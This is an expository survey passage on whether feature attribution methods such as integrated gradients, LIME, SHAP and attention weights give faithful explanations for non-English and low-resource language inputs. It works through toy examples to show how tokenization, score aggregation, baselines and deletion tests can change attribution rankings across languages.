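# Reliability of feature attribution methods for non-English and low-resource language inputs

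## What attribution methods compute and what makes them reliable

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input influenced the output. In a text, the parts are words or pieces of words, and software often shows the scores as a heat map over the sentence. Developers use the scores to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, and people affected by a decision may want them in order to contest it. Researchers built and tested most of these methods on English, so the scores may not be equally reliable for a sentence in Hindi, Thai or Swahili. Assessing this requires knowing what the methods compute and how to tell a good score from a bad one.

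Attribution scores are useful because they can reveal when a classifier with high accuracy relies on words unrelated to its task. In an early example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. The attributions for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

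### What each method computes on one sentence

Take the sentence "The film was not good" and a classifier that outputs its confidence that a review is negative. Real models represent each word by a long list of numbers, its embedding. To keep the arithmetic visible, let an invented model use a single number per word: 1 if the word is there, 0 if it is missing. Suppose that "the", "film" and "was" have no effect, and write $n$ for "not" and $g$ for "good":

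$$F(n,g) = 0.5 + 0.1n - 0.3g + 0.6n^2g$$

The confidence that the review is negative is 0.9 for the whole sentence, 0.2 without "not", 0.6 without "good" and 0.5 without both. So "good" alone points towards a positive review, and the two words together point firmly towards a negative one.

Gradient-based methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input number changes slightly. *Input times gradient* multiplies each input number by its rate. In the full sentence, both inputs equal 1, so the rate for "not" is $0.1 + 1.2ng = 1.3$, the rate for "good" is $-0.3 + 0.6n^2 = 0.3$, and these rates are also the scores. They add up to 1.6, although the two words together raised the confidence by only 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9.

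The error can also run the other way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it produced entirely. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, collects the gradient along the way from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input $x$:

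$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With all words missing as the baseline, $n$ and $g$ both grow from 0 to 1 in step with $\alpha$. The score of "not" is $\int_0^1 (0.1 + 1.2\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = 0.5$, and that of "good" is $\int_0^1 (-0.3 + 0.6\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = -0.1$. Their sum, 0.4, equals the change in output from baseline to sentence. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also holds for paths other than the straight line, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, though the method may then treat two interchangeable inputs differently. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within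 5% of the integral, and they advise users to check that the scores add up to the change in output.

This procedure requires two choices. The first is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros for text, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that no real text has such an embedding. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) instead uses a row of mask tokens, the placeholders with which some models mark hidden words. The second choice is how to combine the scores for each word, because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions and the gradient gives a score for each. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares the two usual ways: the mean, and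 the $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the summed squares. A word with scores of +0.3 and −0.3 on two dimensions gets a mean of 0 and a norm of about 0.42. The norm is never negative, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against the output.

Most current language models contain attention layers, which combine information from different tokens using weights that add up to 1. Attention-based methods use these weights as attribution scores, so the simplest ones need no derivative. For example, *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) uses the last-layer weights of a special token on which the classifier bases its decision. The toy model has no attention layer, but a model with one might put 0.50 on "good", 0.30 on "not" and 0.20 across the other three words. Attention weights are never negative, so they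 too lack a sign. A variant multiplies each weight by its gradient.

Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure how the model's output changes. The simplest method removes one word at a time and scores each word by how much the output drops without it. If the output is 0.9 for the full input, 0.2 without "not" and 0.6 without "good", then "not" scores $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ and "good" scores $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$.

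LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, leaves out many combinations of words. It records each reduced text as a list $z$ of ones and zeros, collects the model's output for it, and fits a straight-line formula $w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(F(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to texts closer to the original, and the fitted $w_i$ are the scores. The five-word toy sentence has 32 versions. If the fit uses each version once and halves its weight for each missing word, the scores are 0.5 for "not", 0.1 for "good" and 0 for the rest. A twenty-word sentence has more than a million versions, so LIME draws a random sample and limits the number of words in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues call the result fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling as one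 of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of words and $F(S)$ the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added one by one. "Not" adds 0.1 if it comes before "good" and 0.7 if it comes after, so its value is 0.4. "Good" adds −0.3 or +0.3, so its value is zero. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which built the SHAP method on this formula, proved that among explanations that add up one score per word, only Shapley values have three properties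 together. The scores sum to the output (together with a constant for the empty input), a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution equal or larger in every context. LIME with its usual weighting does not guarantee all three. In the toy case, its fitted formula gives 0.83 for the full sentence, where the model's confidence is 0.90. Every extra word doubles the number of subsets, so exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute, and SHAP estimates them. One of its estimators is LIME's regression with a different weighting. SHAP's usual shortcut for absent features also assumes that features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

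| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leave one word out | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| LIME (weights halved per missing word) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Depending on the method, "good" is evidence for the negative label, evidence against it, or irrelevant. Each row is correct, but describes a different kind of change in the same function. Even the two methods that guarantee the right total divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues, who found the same divergence in an example of their own, concede that preferring one division over the other is "somewhat subjective". A proof that the scores add up to the right total therefore doesn't show that the ranking of words helps a person understand the model.

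### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper argues that looking at a heat map to see whether it makes sense is the wrong test, because this measures only plausibility. For the newsgroup classifier, an attribution that highlighted "God" and "church" would have looked much more plausible than one that highlighted "Posting", but it would have concealed the defect.

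Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judges because people who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can produce a set of correct explanations to grade against. Human rationales, the words people mark as the reason for a label, show what a model should use, but a good attribution method also has to explain the model's mistakes. Measuring whether explanations help users at their task does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would perform better, although the highlights contain nothing about how the model works. Their worst case is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant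 will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also think that researchers ask too much when they try to certify a method as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so someone will always find an input on which the method fails. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks, models and regions of the input space. The differences between regions matter for other languages because Urdu sentences form a different region of a model's input space from English ones, and a method can be faithful enough in English but not in Urdu.

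### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

Since people cannot grade faithfulness, most tests leave it to the model: remove the words with the highest scores and see whether its confidence falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets with human-marked rationales, turned this idea into two measures that almost all later work uses. Let $m(x)$ be the model's confidence in its original prediction for input $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale, here the top-scored words. Then

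$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale and $m(r)$ is the confidence when the model receives only the rationale. High comprehensiveness is good, because removing important words ought to hurt. With these formulas low sufficiency is good, because the important words alone ought to preserve the confidence.

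For the toy sentence and the rationale "not", comprehensiveness is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ and sufficiency is $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$. The rationale "good" is worse on both measures, with 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. With both words in the rationale, sufficiency reaches its ideal value of 0, but comprehensiveness falls to $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. This happens because "good" without "not" pushes the model towards the opposite label, so deleting "not" alone lowers the model's score more than deleting both words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume that parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Negation violates this assumption because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

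Papers differ on whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better, so their results are easy to misread when compared. Zaman and Belinkov keep the original formula, where lower is better. Zhao and Aletras subtract the drop from 1 and then rescale the result so that an empty input gets 0, which makes higher better. For the rationale "not", the same drop gives 0.3 under the original formula, 0.7 after the subtraction and $(0.7 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = 0.25$ after the rescaling.

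The length of the rationale matters too, so DeYoung and colleagues average over several lengths: the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. And because a raw score means little by itself, they report a random baseline, the score of randomly ranked tokens. (A later variant counts how many random token sets a rationale beats, its win rate.) Their results on English film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, show why the reference point is worth having:

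| Film reviews | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders in the two columns, so the most plausible scores were the least faithful by this test. The pattern did not hold on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where LIME led in both columns. On the same dataset, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random scores. Lower is better, so ranking the words at random would have worked at least as well.

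A text with half its words missing hardly resembles anything in the training data, so in all these tests a model may lose confidence because the text is broken and not because the missing words were important. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same worry about altered images in 2017, which is why they relied on proofs instead of experiments. Hase and colleagues observe that, for a single trained model, removing the words certainly caused the drop in confidence, but people expect the drop to reveal what the model *learned* about those words. Suppose that a model has learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a test replaces a word with the mask token. No training example contained that token, so the model's output for it depends on random starting values and training settings, which therefore affect every score in the test. The same objection applies to leave-one-out,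 LIME and SHAP, because they also delete words.

How much accuracy a model loses when tokens are removed depends on how they are removed. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two English datasets, removed the same random tokens in five different ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Masking the tokens and blocking the model's attention to them reduced accuracy least. Replacing their embeddings with zeros reduced it by up to 10.45 percentage points more than masking did, for BERT on film-review sentences. Deleting the tokens from the text also reduced accuracy more than the best method did.

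They then retrained models on a mixture of full texts and texts from which they had randomly removed most tokens, so that the models became familiar with gaps. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and improved robustness to missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness that a random search could find also fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. The difference is not the exact share of "damage" in the original score, since the retrained model is a different model. Still, a score that changes so much with the model's exposure to gaps is an unreliable measure of importance, and an analyst who can only query a finished model cannot retrain it this way.

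### The dispute over attention

Researchers in this field have argued most about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that these weights agree poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that shuffling them, or finding very different ones, can leave the output almost unchanged. They concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the poor agreement but disputed the rest of the argument. They argued that a model's attention is trained together with its other parts, so substituting different weights for each sentence does not produce an alternative model. They also found that uniform weights did about as well as learned ones on two news datasets (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), which makes those datasets unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions. When they trained whole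 models to reach the same outputs with different attention, the substitute weights were less informative on most datasets. On film reviews, a simple word-by-word classifier scored 0.905 when guided by the original weights and 0.700 with the substitutes, but on a dataset about anaemia diagnoses the substitutes did just as well. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words until the model's decision changed and found, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), that attention multiplied by its gradient ranks words better than attention alone. Bastings and Filippova (2020), cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), asked why researchers should focus on attention when methods designed for attribution exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews later work in which the usefulness of attention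 as explanation depends heavily on the task. The evidence suggests that attention weights sometimes carry information about importance, but that one has to check this for each model and task. Wiegreffe and Pinter used only English datasets and LSTMs, an older design than today's language models, so the dispute does not settle whether attention is reliable for other languages.

### Tokens, multilingual models and low-resource languages

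The toy example treated words as the units of input, but real models work with tokens. Before training a model, its developers fit a tokenizer to a sample of text. The tokenizer is a program that splits any input into entries from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while rarer ones are split into pieces. The Swahili word *hawatakuja*, "they will not come", might for example become *ha*, *wata*, *ku* and *ja*. A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word. A five-word sentence split into five tokens has a fertility of 1, while a four-word translation split into ten tokens has a fertility of 2.5. An attribution method scores tokens, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores of a word's pieces into one score for the word, and the result can depend on how finely the tokenizer splits the text.

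Fertility depends on how much of the vocabulary a language gets. A single-language model uses all its entries for one language, whereas a multilingual model covers many languages with one tokenizer and one set of parameters. The two multilingual models in most experiments on this subject are mBERT, trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and XLM-R, trained on web text in 100. According to figures collected by Zhao and Aletras, mBERT has about 106,000 vocabulary entries and XLM-R has 250,000. Divided evenly, that would be about 1,000 and 2,500 entries per language, compared with 30,000 for the English BERT. These averages are only a rough guide to how few entries each language gets, because languages with a common script share many entries and the actual division is far from even.

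A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models. The number of speakers is a poor guide to this. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet the Hindi RoBERTa in Zhao and Aletras's comparison was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, while the Spanish one was trained on 135 billion. These figures partly reflect what developers chose to collect. The Chinese model was trained on only 0.4 billion tokens, all from Wikipedia, even though Chinese text is plentiful. The comparison deliberately covered only widely spoken languages, and developers could at least build single-language models for Hindi, Spanish and French.

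The languages in which we would most like to check attribution methods also have the least data for doing so. A deletion test needs a classifier that works in the language, which requires labelled examples, and a plausibility test needs speakers to mark rationales. Zhao and Aletras could not find identical datasets in all five of their languages, so they used similar tasks. Zaman and Belinkov found that earlier plausibility tests had used only English because no multilingual dataset with highlighted words existed, so they built one by transferring English highlights to translations.

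## How the language of an input can change the scores

Two translations of a sentence can have the same meaning but receive different attribution scores. The tokenizer may split one into many more pieces, and the model may have learned one of the languages far better than the other. The evidence for such effects varies. Some are *derived*, meaning they follow from a method's definition. These occur whenever a model behaves as the example assumes, but the derivation does not establish how often models do. Researchers have *measured* others in trained models. The rest are *conjectured*, meaning they are plausible but have not been tested directly.

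| Possible cause | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Splitting a word changes its share of the credit | Derived |
| The rule for combining piece scores changes the ranking of words | Derived; the one measurement below concerns longer stretches of text |
| Rationale lengths counted in tokens hold fewer whole words | Derived; measured only indirectly |
| Deletion leaves fragments of words | Derived; effect on scores not measured |
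| Deletion breaks grammatical agreement | Conjectured |
| The baseline favours some tokens over others | Derived; its link to language is conjectured |
| The model has rarely seen some tokens in training | Conjectured |

### A word in three pieces

Suppose that a tokenizer splits one word into the pieces $a$, $b$ and $c$ and keeps another word, $d$, whole. Each letter is 1 if the token is there and 0 if it is missing. The long word adds 1.0 to the output, but only if all three pieces are there, and the short word adds 0.4:

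$$F = abc + 0.4d$$

Suppose a long word is split into three tokens and adds 1.0 to the model's output only when all three are present, while a short word, the single token $d$, always adds 0.4. Shapley values average what each token adds over every order in which the tokens can be added. Each piece of the long word comes last of the three in a third of the orders, so each scores 0.33, while $d$ scores 0.40. The short word therefore ranks first, although the long word matters two and a half times as much. Removing one token at a time reverses the ranking, because losing any piece removes the whole 1.0, so each piece scores 1.0 and $d$ scores 0.4.

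Now suppose instead that any single piece is enough for the model to recognise the word:

$$F = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)(1-c) + 0.4d$$

Removing one piece now leaves the output unchanged, because the other two are enough to produce it, so one-at-a-time removal gives each piece a score of 0. Each piece's Shapley value is again 0.33, because each is added first in a third of the orders. Among gradient-based methods, input times gradient agrees with one-at-a-time removal in both cases, and integrated gradients agrees with Shapley values.

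| Units and method | Long word, all pieces needed | Long word, any piece suffices | Short word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, one-at-a-time removal | 1.0 per piece | 0 per piece | 0.4 |
| Tokens, Shapley values | 0.33 per piece | 0.33 per piece | 0.4 |
| Whole words, either method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The last row shows the fix, which is to always add and remove the three pieces together. The long word then adds 1.0 in every order, and removing it subtracts 1.0. Both methods therefore rank it first, however the model uses the pieces.

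With $k$ pieces, each piece's Shapley value is $1/k$. If a tokenizer cut the long word in two, each piece would score 0.5, still above the short word. With three or more pieces, each would score below the short word, so higher fertility can change the top-ranked token even if the model uses both words as before. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) name this dilution as a mechanism behind differences between languages, but they don't test it separately, and they found that tokenization alone did not explain their results in six languages. Real models also don't always spread a word's importance evenly. According to *DePass* (2025), which introduces another attribution method, scores may disperse across a word's pieces, but a high score on one piece can also mark the piece that triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

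Splitting can also give a word too much credit. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that Shapley values divide every joint effect evenly among the units that take part in it. Their example is "raining cats and dogs", which a model may recognise as heavy rain only when all the words are there. If "raining" is one token, it gets a quarter of the effect. If the tokenizer splits it into "rain" and "-ing", five tokens share the effect and the two pieces together get two fifths. The other words lose credit although their meaning hasn't changed. Similarly, a one-token negation that acts jointly with a three-token adjective gets a quarter of the effect, but it would get half if each word were a single unit.

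Adding up the piece scores doesn't undo this shift. Zheng and colleagues define a word score that also gives two fifths, and they show that the piece scores add up to it if the model reacts to the pieces only when all of them are present. A Shapley calculation with whole words as units gives a quarter instead. Zheng and colleagues' tests on English film reviews suggest that models do treat some groups of words as units. On a scale from 0 to 1, "mesmerizing performances" scored about 0.74 in both BERT-large and LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.425 in BERT-large. These groups consist of whole English words, so the results give little evidence of how a model treats the pieces of a Swahili verb.

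Perturbation-based methods work easily with whole-word units. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that most methods have no agreed way to combine the scores of several tokens, but a Shapley calculation can treat a group of tokens as a single player. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) did something similar with mBERT, using nine players for the target word and the positions around it.

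The choice of units also changes attribution scores for current models. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since extended to recent models, Mohammadi (2024) asked language models to choose between two flights and computed how much credit the prices and travel times received. For Qwen 3.8 27B, their median share was 19.1% with every word as a separate player. It ranged from 16.4% to 24.6% with other placeholders for missing words and other output scales, and it rose when words were grouped into larger players. Removing a single price changed the answer by several times the price's Shapley value because, much as in the worked example, a lone price means little when most other words are missing. All the prompts were in English, so the study measured the effect of grouping, not of language.

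### Combining the scores of the pieces

Many analysts keep the token scores and combine them afterwards. In an example from Zhao and Aletras, the Spanish word *desagradable* ("unpleasant") is a single token for their Spanish BERT, but mBERT splits it into "desa", "##grada" and "##ble", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Suppose an attribution method scores the mBERT tokens in the phrase *servicio lento y desagradable* ("slow and unpleasant service"). In this invented case, the three pieces of *desagradable* get 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, while *lento* and *servicio*, each a single token, get 0.40 and 0.25.

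| Rule | *desagradable* | *lento* | *servicio* | Rank of *desagradable* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3 |

The token scores are identical in all three rows. A reader who sees only the heat map cannot tell whether *desagradable* ranked last because it had no effect on the model's output or because the software averaged the token scores.

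Some rules favour split words even when the scores contain no information. If a method assigns each token a random number between 0 and 1, a one-token word scores 0.5 on average. A three-piece word averages 1.5 under the sum and 0.75 under the maximum, so both rules would tend to rank it first. The average doesn't have this bias, but it gives a low score to a word whose importance is concentrated in one piece. The sum is most biased for methods whose scores cannot be negative, such as attention weights or the $L_2$ norm over embedding dimensions, because each extra piece can only raise the total. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum when it compares BERT attributions with human rationales, so that every method is compared with the same word-level reference. This makes the comparison fair between methods that score the same pieces, but not between words with different numbers of pieces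 or languages with different fertility.

Summing the pieces' scores suits Shapley values and integrated gradients because their scores add up to a meaningful total. In the worked example, it gives the long word the correct score of 1.0. It fails for one-at-a-time removal, where the long word gets 3.0 if the model needs all three pieces and 0 if any one piece is enough. In the second case, each piece scores 0, so no rule for combining the scores can recover the right answer.

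Some evidence indicates that the rule matters less in practice than these examples suggest. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trends whether it summed the token scores or took their maximum. Treating each group of tokens as one unit also changed little, except for input times gradient on one task. But each group was a whole example within a prompt, and differences that would decide the ranking of two words can even out across that many tokens.

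Whole words are not always the best unit either. In Turkish, *gelmedi* ("did not come") consists of *gel* ("come"), the negation *me* and the past ending *di*. A single score for the word cannot show whether the negation drove the model's decision. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) shows heat maps for tokenizers that split words into such parts, with high scores on negation and on endings that change a word's part of speech. These heat maps show only that the scores are plausible to a human reader, though the study presents them as a sign of transparent, linguistically grounded behaviour.

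Chinese and Thai present a further difficulty because they are written without spaces between words. The analyst must first choose a program that finds the word boundaries, and some strings can be divided in more than one way. The Thai string ตากลม can be *tak lom*, "exposed to the wind", or *ta klom*, "round eyes". The two divisions group the same letters into different units, so they can produce different word scores. Zhao and Aletras left Chinese out of their analysis of fertility because of the missing spaces. Scores also depend on the choice of units in data other than text, as the title of *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) indicates. In text, the language affects how much freedom the analyst has in choosing them.

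Splitting also affects attributions for the model's output. A generative model writes a long word one token at a time, and each token has its own attribution. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) handles this by explaining only the first token of a split word. If the first token of the Swahili *hawatakuja* ("they will not come") is "ha", its attribution would explain why the model began a negative verb but not why the verb was "come".

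### Deletion in another grammar

Deletion tests depend on tokens too, because they usually set the length of a rationale as a percentage of the input's tokens. For a ten-word sentence with a fertility of 1, the top 20% is two words. With a fertility of 3, it is six tokens, which may form two complete words or be parts of six different words.

In the worked example where the long word needs all its pieces, this is enough to make the best rationale differ between the two standard measures. The full output is 1.4, and a 25% rationale contains one of the four tokens. A piece of the long word is the best choice by comprehensiveness, since removing it lowers the output by 1.0 and removing $d$ lowers it by only 0.4. The best choice by sufficiency is $d$, because the output falls by 1.0 when only $d$ is kept and by the full 1.4 when only one piece is kept. With whole words as units, the long word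 is the best choice by both measures.

Zhao and Aletras suspected that fixed rationale lengths bias such tests, and compared mBERT with Spanish BERT at two lengths. When rationales held 10% of the tokens, sufficiency relative to a random baseline was 0.236 higher for mBERT, averaged over five attribution methods. At 50%, the gap was 0.027 and not statistically significant. In Hindi, the gap wasn't significant at either length. The Spanish result shows that the conclusion can depend on the chosen length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how the tokenizers split words. Many predictions stay the same when half of the text is kept, whichever words that half contains, so differences would probably shrink at 50% even with identical tokenizers.

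Deleting tokens can also leave fragments. If a test removes "desa" from the Spanish phrase, the next piece attaches to the word before it, and the model receives the equivalent of *servicio lento ygradable*. The tokenizer didn't split the word after the negative prefix *des-*, whose removal would have left *agradable* ("pleasant") and reversed the meaning. The Swahili verb does allow this, since removing "ha" from *hawatakuja* leaves *watakuja*, "they will come". The analyst could then learn something about negation from the drop in output. Deleting a token can therefore produce either gibberish or a well-formed sentence with the opposite meaning, depending on where the tokenizer cuts.

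Deleting whole words avoids fragments but can still make a sentence ungrammatical. It is only a conjecture that this harms attributions more in languages with many word endings, and the harm may even be smaller. For example, the Spanish *ella no quiere ir* ("she does not want to go") remains grammatical without *ella* because the verb already indicates the person, while the English translation does not remain grammatical without "she".

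Grammatical agreement may cause further problems because it repeats information. In *las niñas cansadas* ("the tired girls"), all three words mark the plural. If a model needs only one of these marks, removing one word at a time would give none of the words credit for the plural, because the other two still mark it. Shapley values spread credit over repeated information, but *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact Shapley explanations can violate a consistency requirement for redundant features.

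### Baselines and rarely seen tokens

Zhao and Aletras used the zero vector as the baseline for integrated gradients. With this baseline, the method multiplies a token's embedding by the average gradient. If two tokens both have an average gradient of 0.2, and their embeddings have the values 1 and 2, their scores are 0.2 and 0.4. A token can therefore score higher just because its embedding is further from zero.

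This may disadvantage some languages, depending on where their embeddings lie. The case for the zero vector assumes that training shrinks the embeddings of unimportant words. A token from a low-resource language may have had too few training examples for this to happen, so its embedding may still be close to its random starting value. Its distance from zero would then partly reflect how rare the token is. We can't tell from the formula whether rare tokens would score too high or too low, and a different baseline may not help. A mask token has a trained embedding, but a multilingual model learned it mostly from the languages with the most text. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses another option for one of its methods, a sequence in which every token has the ID number 0, but the meaning of that ID depends on the tokenizer.

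Gradients may also be less reliable for tokens with few training examples. Such tokens could be a milder case of the unseen mask token that Hase and colleagues described. If so, when two copies of the same classifier are trained from different starting values, their gradients should differ more for rare tokens than for common ones. Testing this could separate the effect of rarity from the effect of splitting, because some rare words are single tokens and some common words are split into several.

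### Failures that have nothing to do with language

Attribution methods can also fail for reasons that would apply equally to English. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for any moderately rich class of models, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Neural networks easily meet this condition. A method is complete if its scores add up to the right total, and linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

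The difficulty appears even with a single input number $t$. Let the baseline be $t = 0$ and the actual input $t = 1$. One model's output is $F(t) = t$. Another's rises from 0 to 2 by $t = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $t = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 overall, so any method that satisfies completeness gives $t$ a score of 1 in both cases. A slight increase in $t$ beyond 1 raises the first model's output and, if its line continues, lowers the second's, but a reader cannot tell the two models apart from the score alone.

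The theorems show that these methods *can* fail, but not how often they fail on trained language models. They also don't cover one-at-a-time removal, LIME or attention weights, which are not complete, but this is no evidence that those methods are better. The main implication for multilingual work is that it needs controls. If integrated gradients misleads an analyst about a Hindi review, the language is only one possible cause, and the comparison needs an English result for the same method, model and task.

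*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of features that tend to occur together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, the ranking of two features with equal effects flipped about half the time. Pieces of one word often occur together, so their ranking relative to each other may mean nothing. This also applies to English, but a language with higher fertility has more pieces per word.

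Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a concrete question and evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to test whether a classifier relies on surnames, one can replace the surname in a text with fifty others and count how often the label changes. This works in any language if someone can write natural replacements. In a language with rich agreement, that may mean changing other words in the sentence too.

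### A poor explanation or a poor model

An odd-looking attribution in a low-resource language may be a faulty explanation, or it may correctly describe a model that learned the language badly. Suppose a sentiment classifier had only a few hundred Spanish training examples, in which most words ending in *-ble* were positive, such as *amable* ("kind") and *agradable* ("pleasant"). The model might learn "##ble" as a sign of praise. A faithful method would then score "##ble" in *desagradable* ("unpleasant") as evidence for a positive review. A Spanish speaker would find this score absurd, but the error is in the model. A method that highlighted the whole word as negative would look right and hide the defect. Merging the word's three pieces into one unit could also hide it, so this fix for word rankings is unsuitable for finding such errors.

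Splitting a word into several tokens can affect the model directly. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models gave a string significantly more probability when it had its own vocabulary entry than when the tokenizer split it, and that this effect grew during training. Most of the experiments used small English models. If a model does treat split words differently, a faithful attribution should show it, and part of the difference in scores between languages is then not an error in the attribution method.

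Researchers disagree about how much splitting words harms a model. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) cites one study in which a tokenizer that follows Spanish word structure improved results, and another in which ordinary word pieces and single characters performed about equally well on average across 17 languages. This disagreement matters for interpreting Zhao and Aletras, who swapped tokenizers between models and concluded that tokenization drives most differences in faithfulness. Swapping a tokenizer also replaces embeddings, so their experiment changed both the model and the units that the attribution method scores.

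Zhao and Aletras's examples show how hard it is to tell from reading a rationale whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. The rationales of multilingual models contained more pronouns, prepositions and articles, while those of single-language models contained more nouns and adjectives. Zhao and Aletras suspect that single-language models are more specialised, in which case the multilingual rationales would accurately reflect a weaker model. The same pattern could also arise from the dilution of scores across tokens, because the tokenizer splits long nouns but leaves prepositions and articles whole, as they are usually short.

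Changing the highlighted words can show which explanation is right. If replacing a preposition with another suitable one changes the output more than replacing randomly chosen words does, the model really uses prepositions, and a better attribution method will not help. If the output barely changes, the attribution is more likely to be wrong, unless the model got the same information from elsewhere in the sentence.

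## Tests that compare the same sentence across translations

Zaman and Belinkov give a multilingual classifier an English sentence and its translation, compute attribution scores for both, and check whether the high scores fall on corresponding words. This test uses only natural sentences, so it avoids the broken ones that deletion tests create by removing words.

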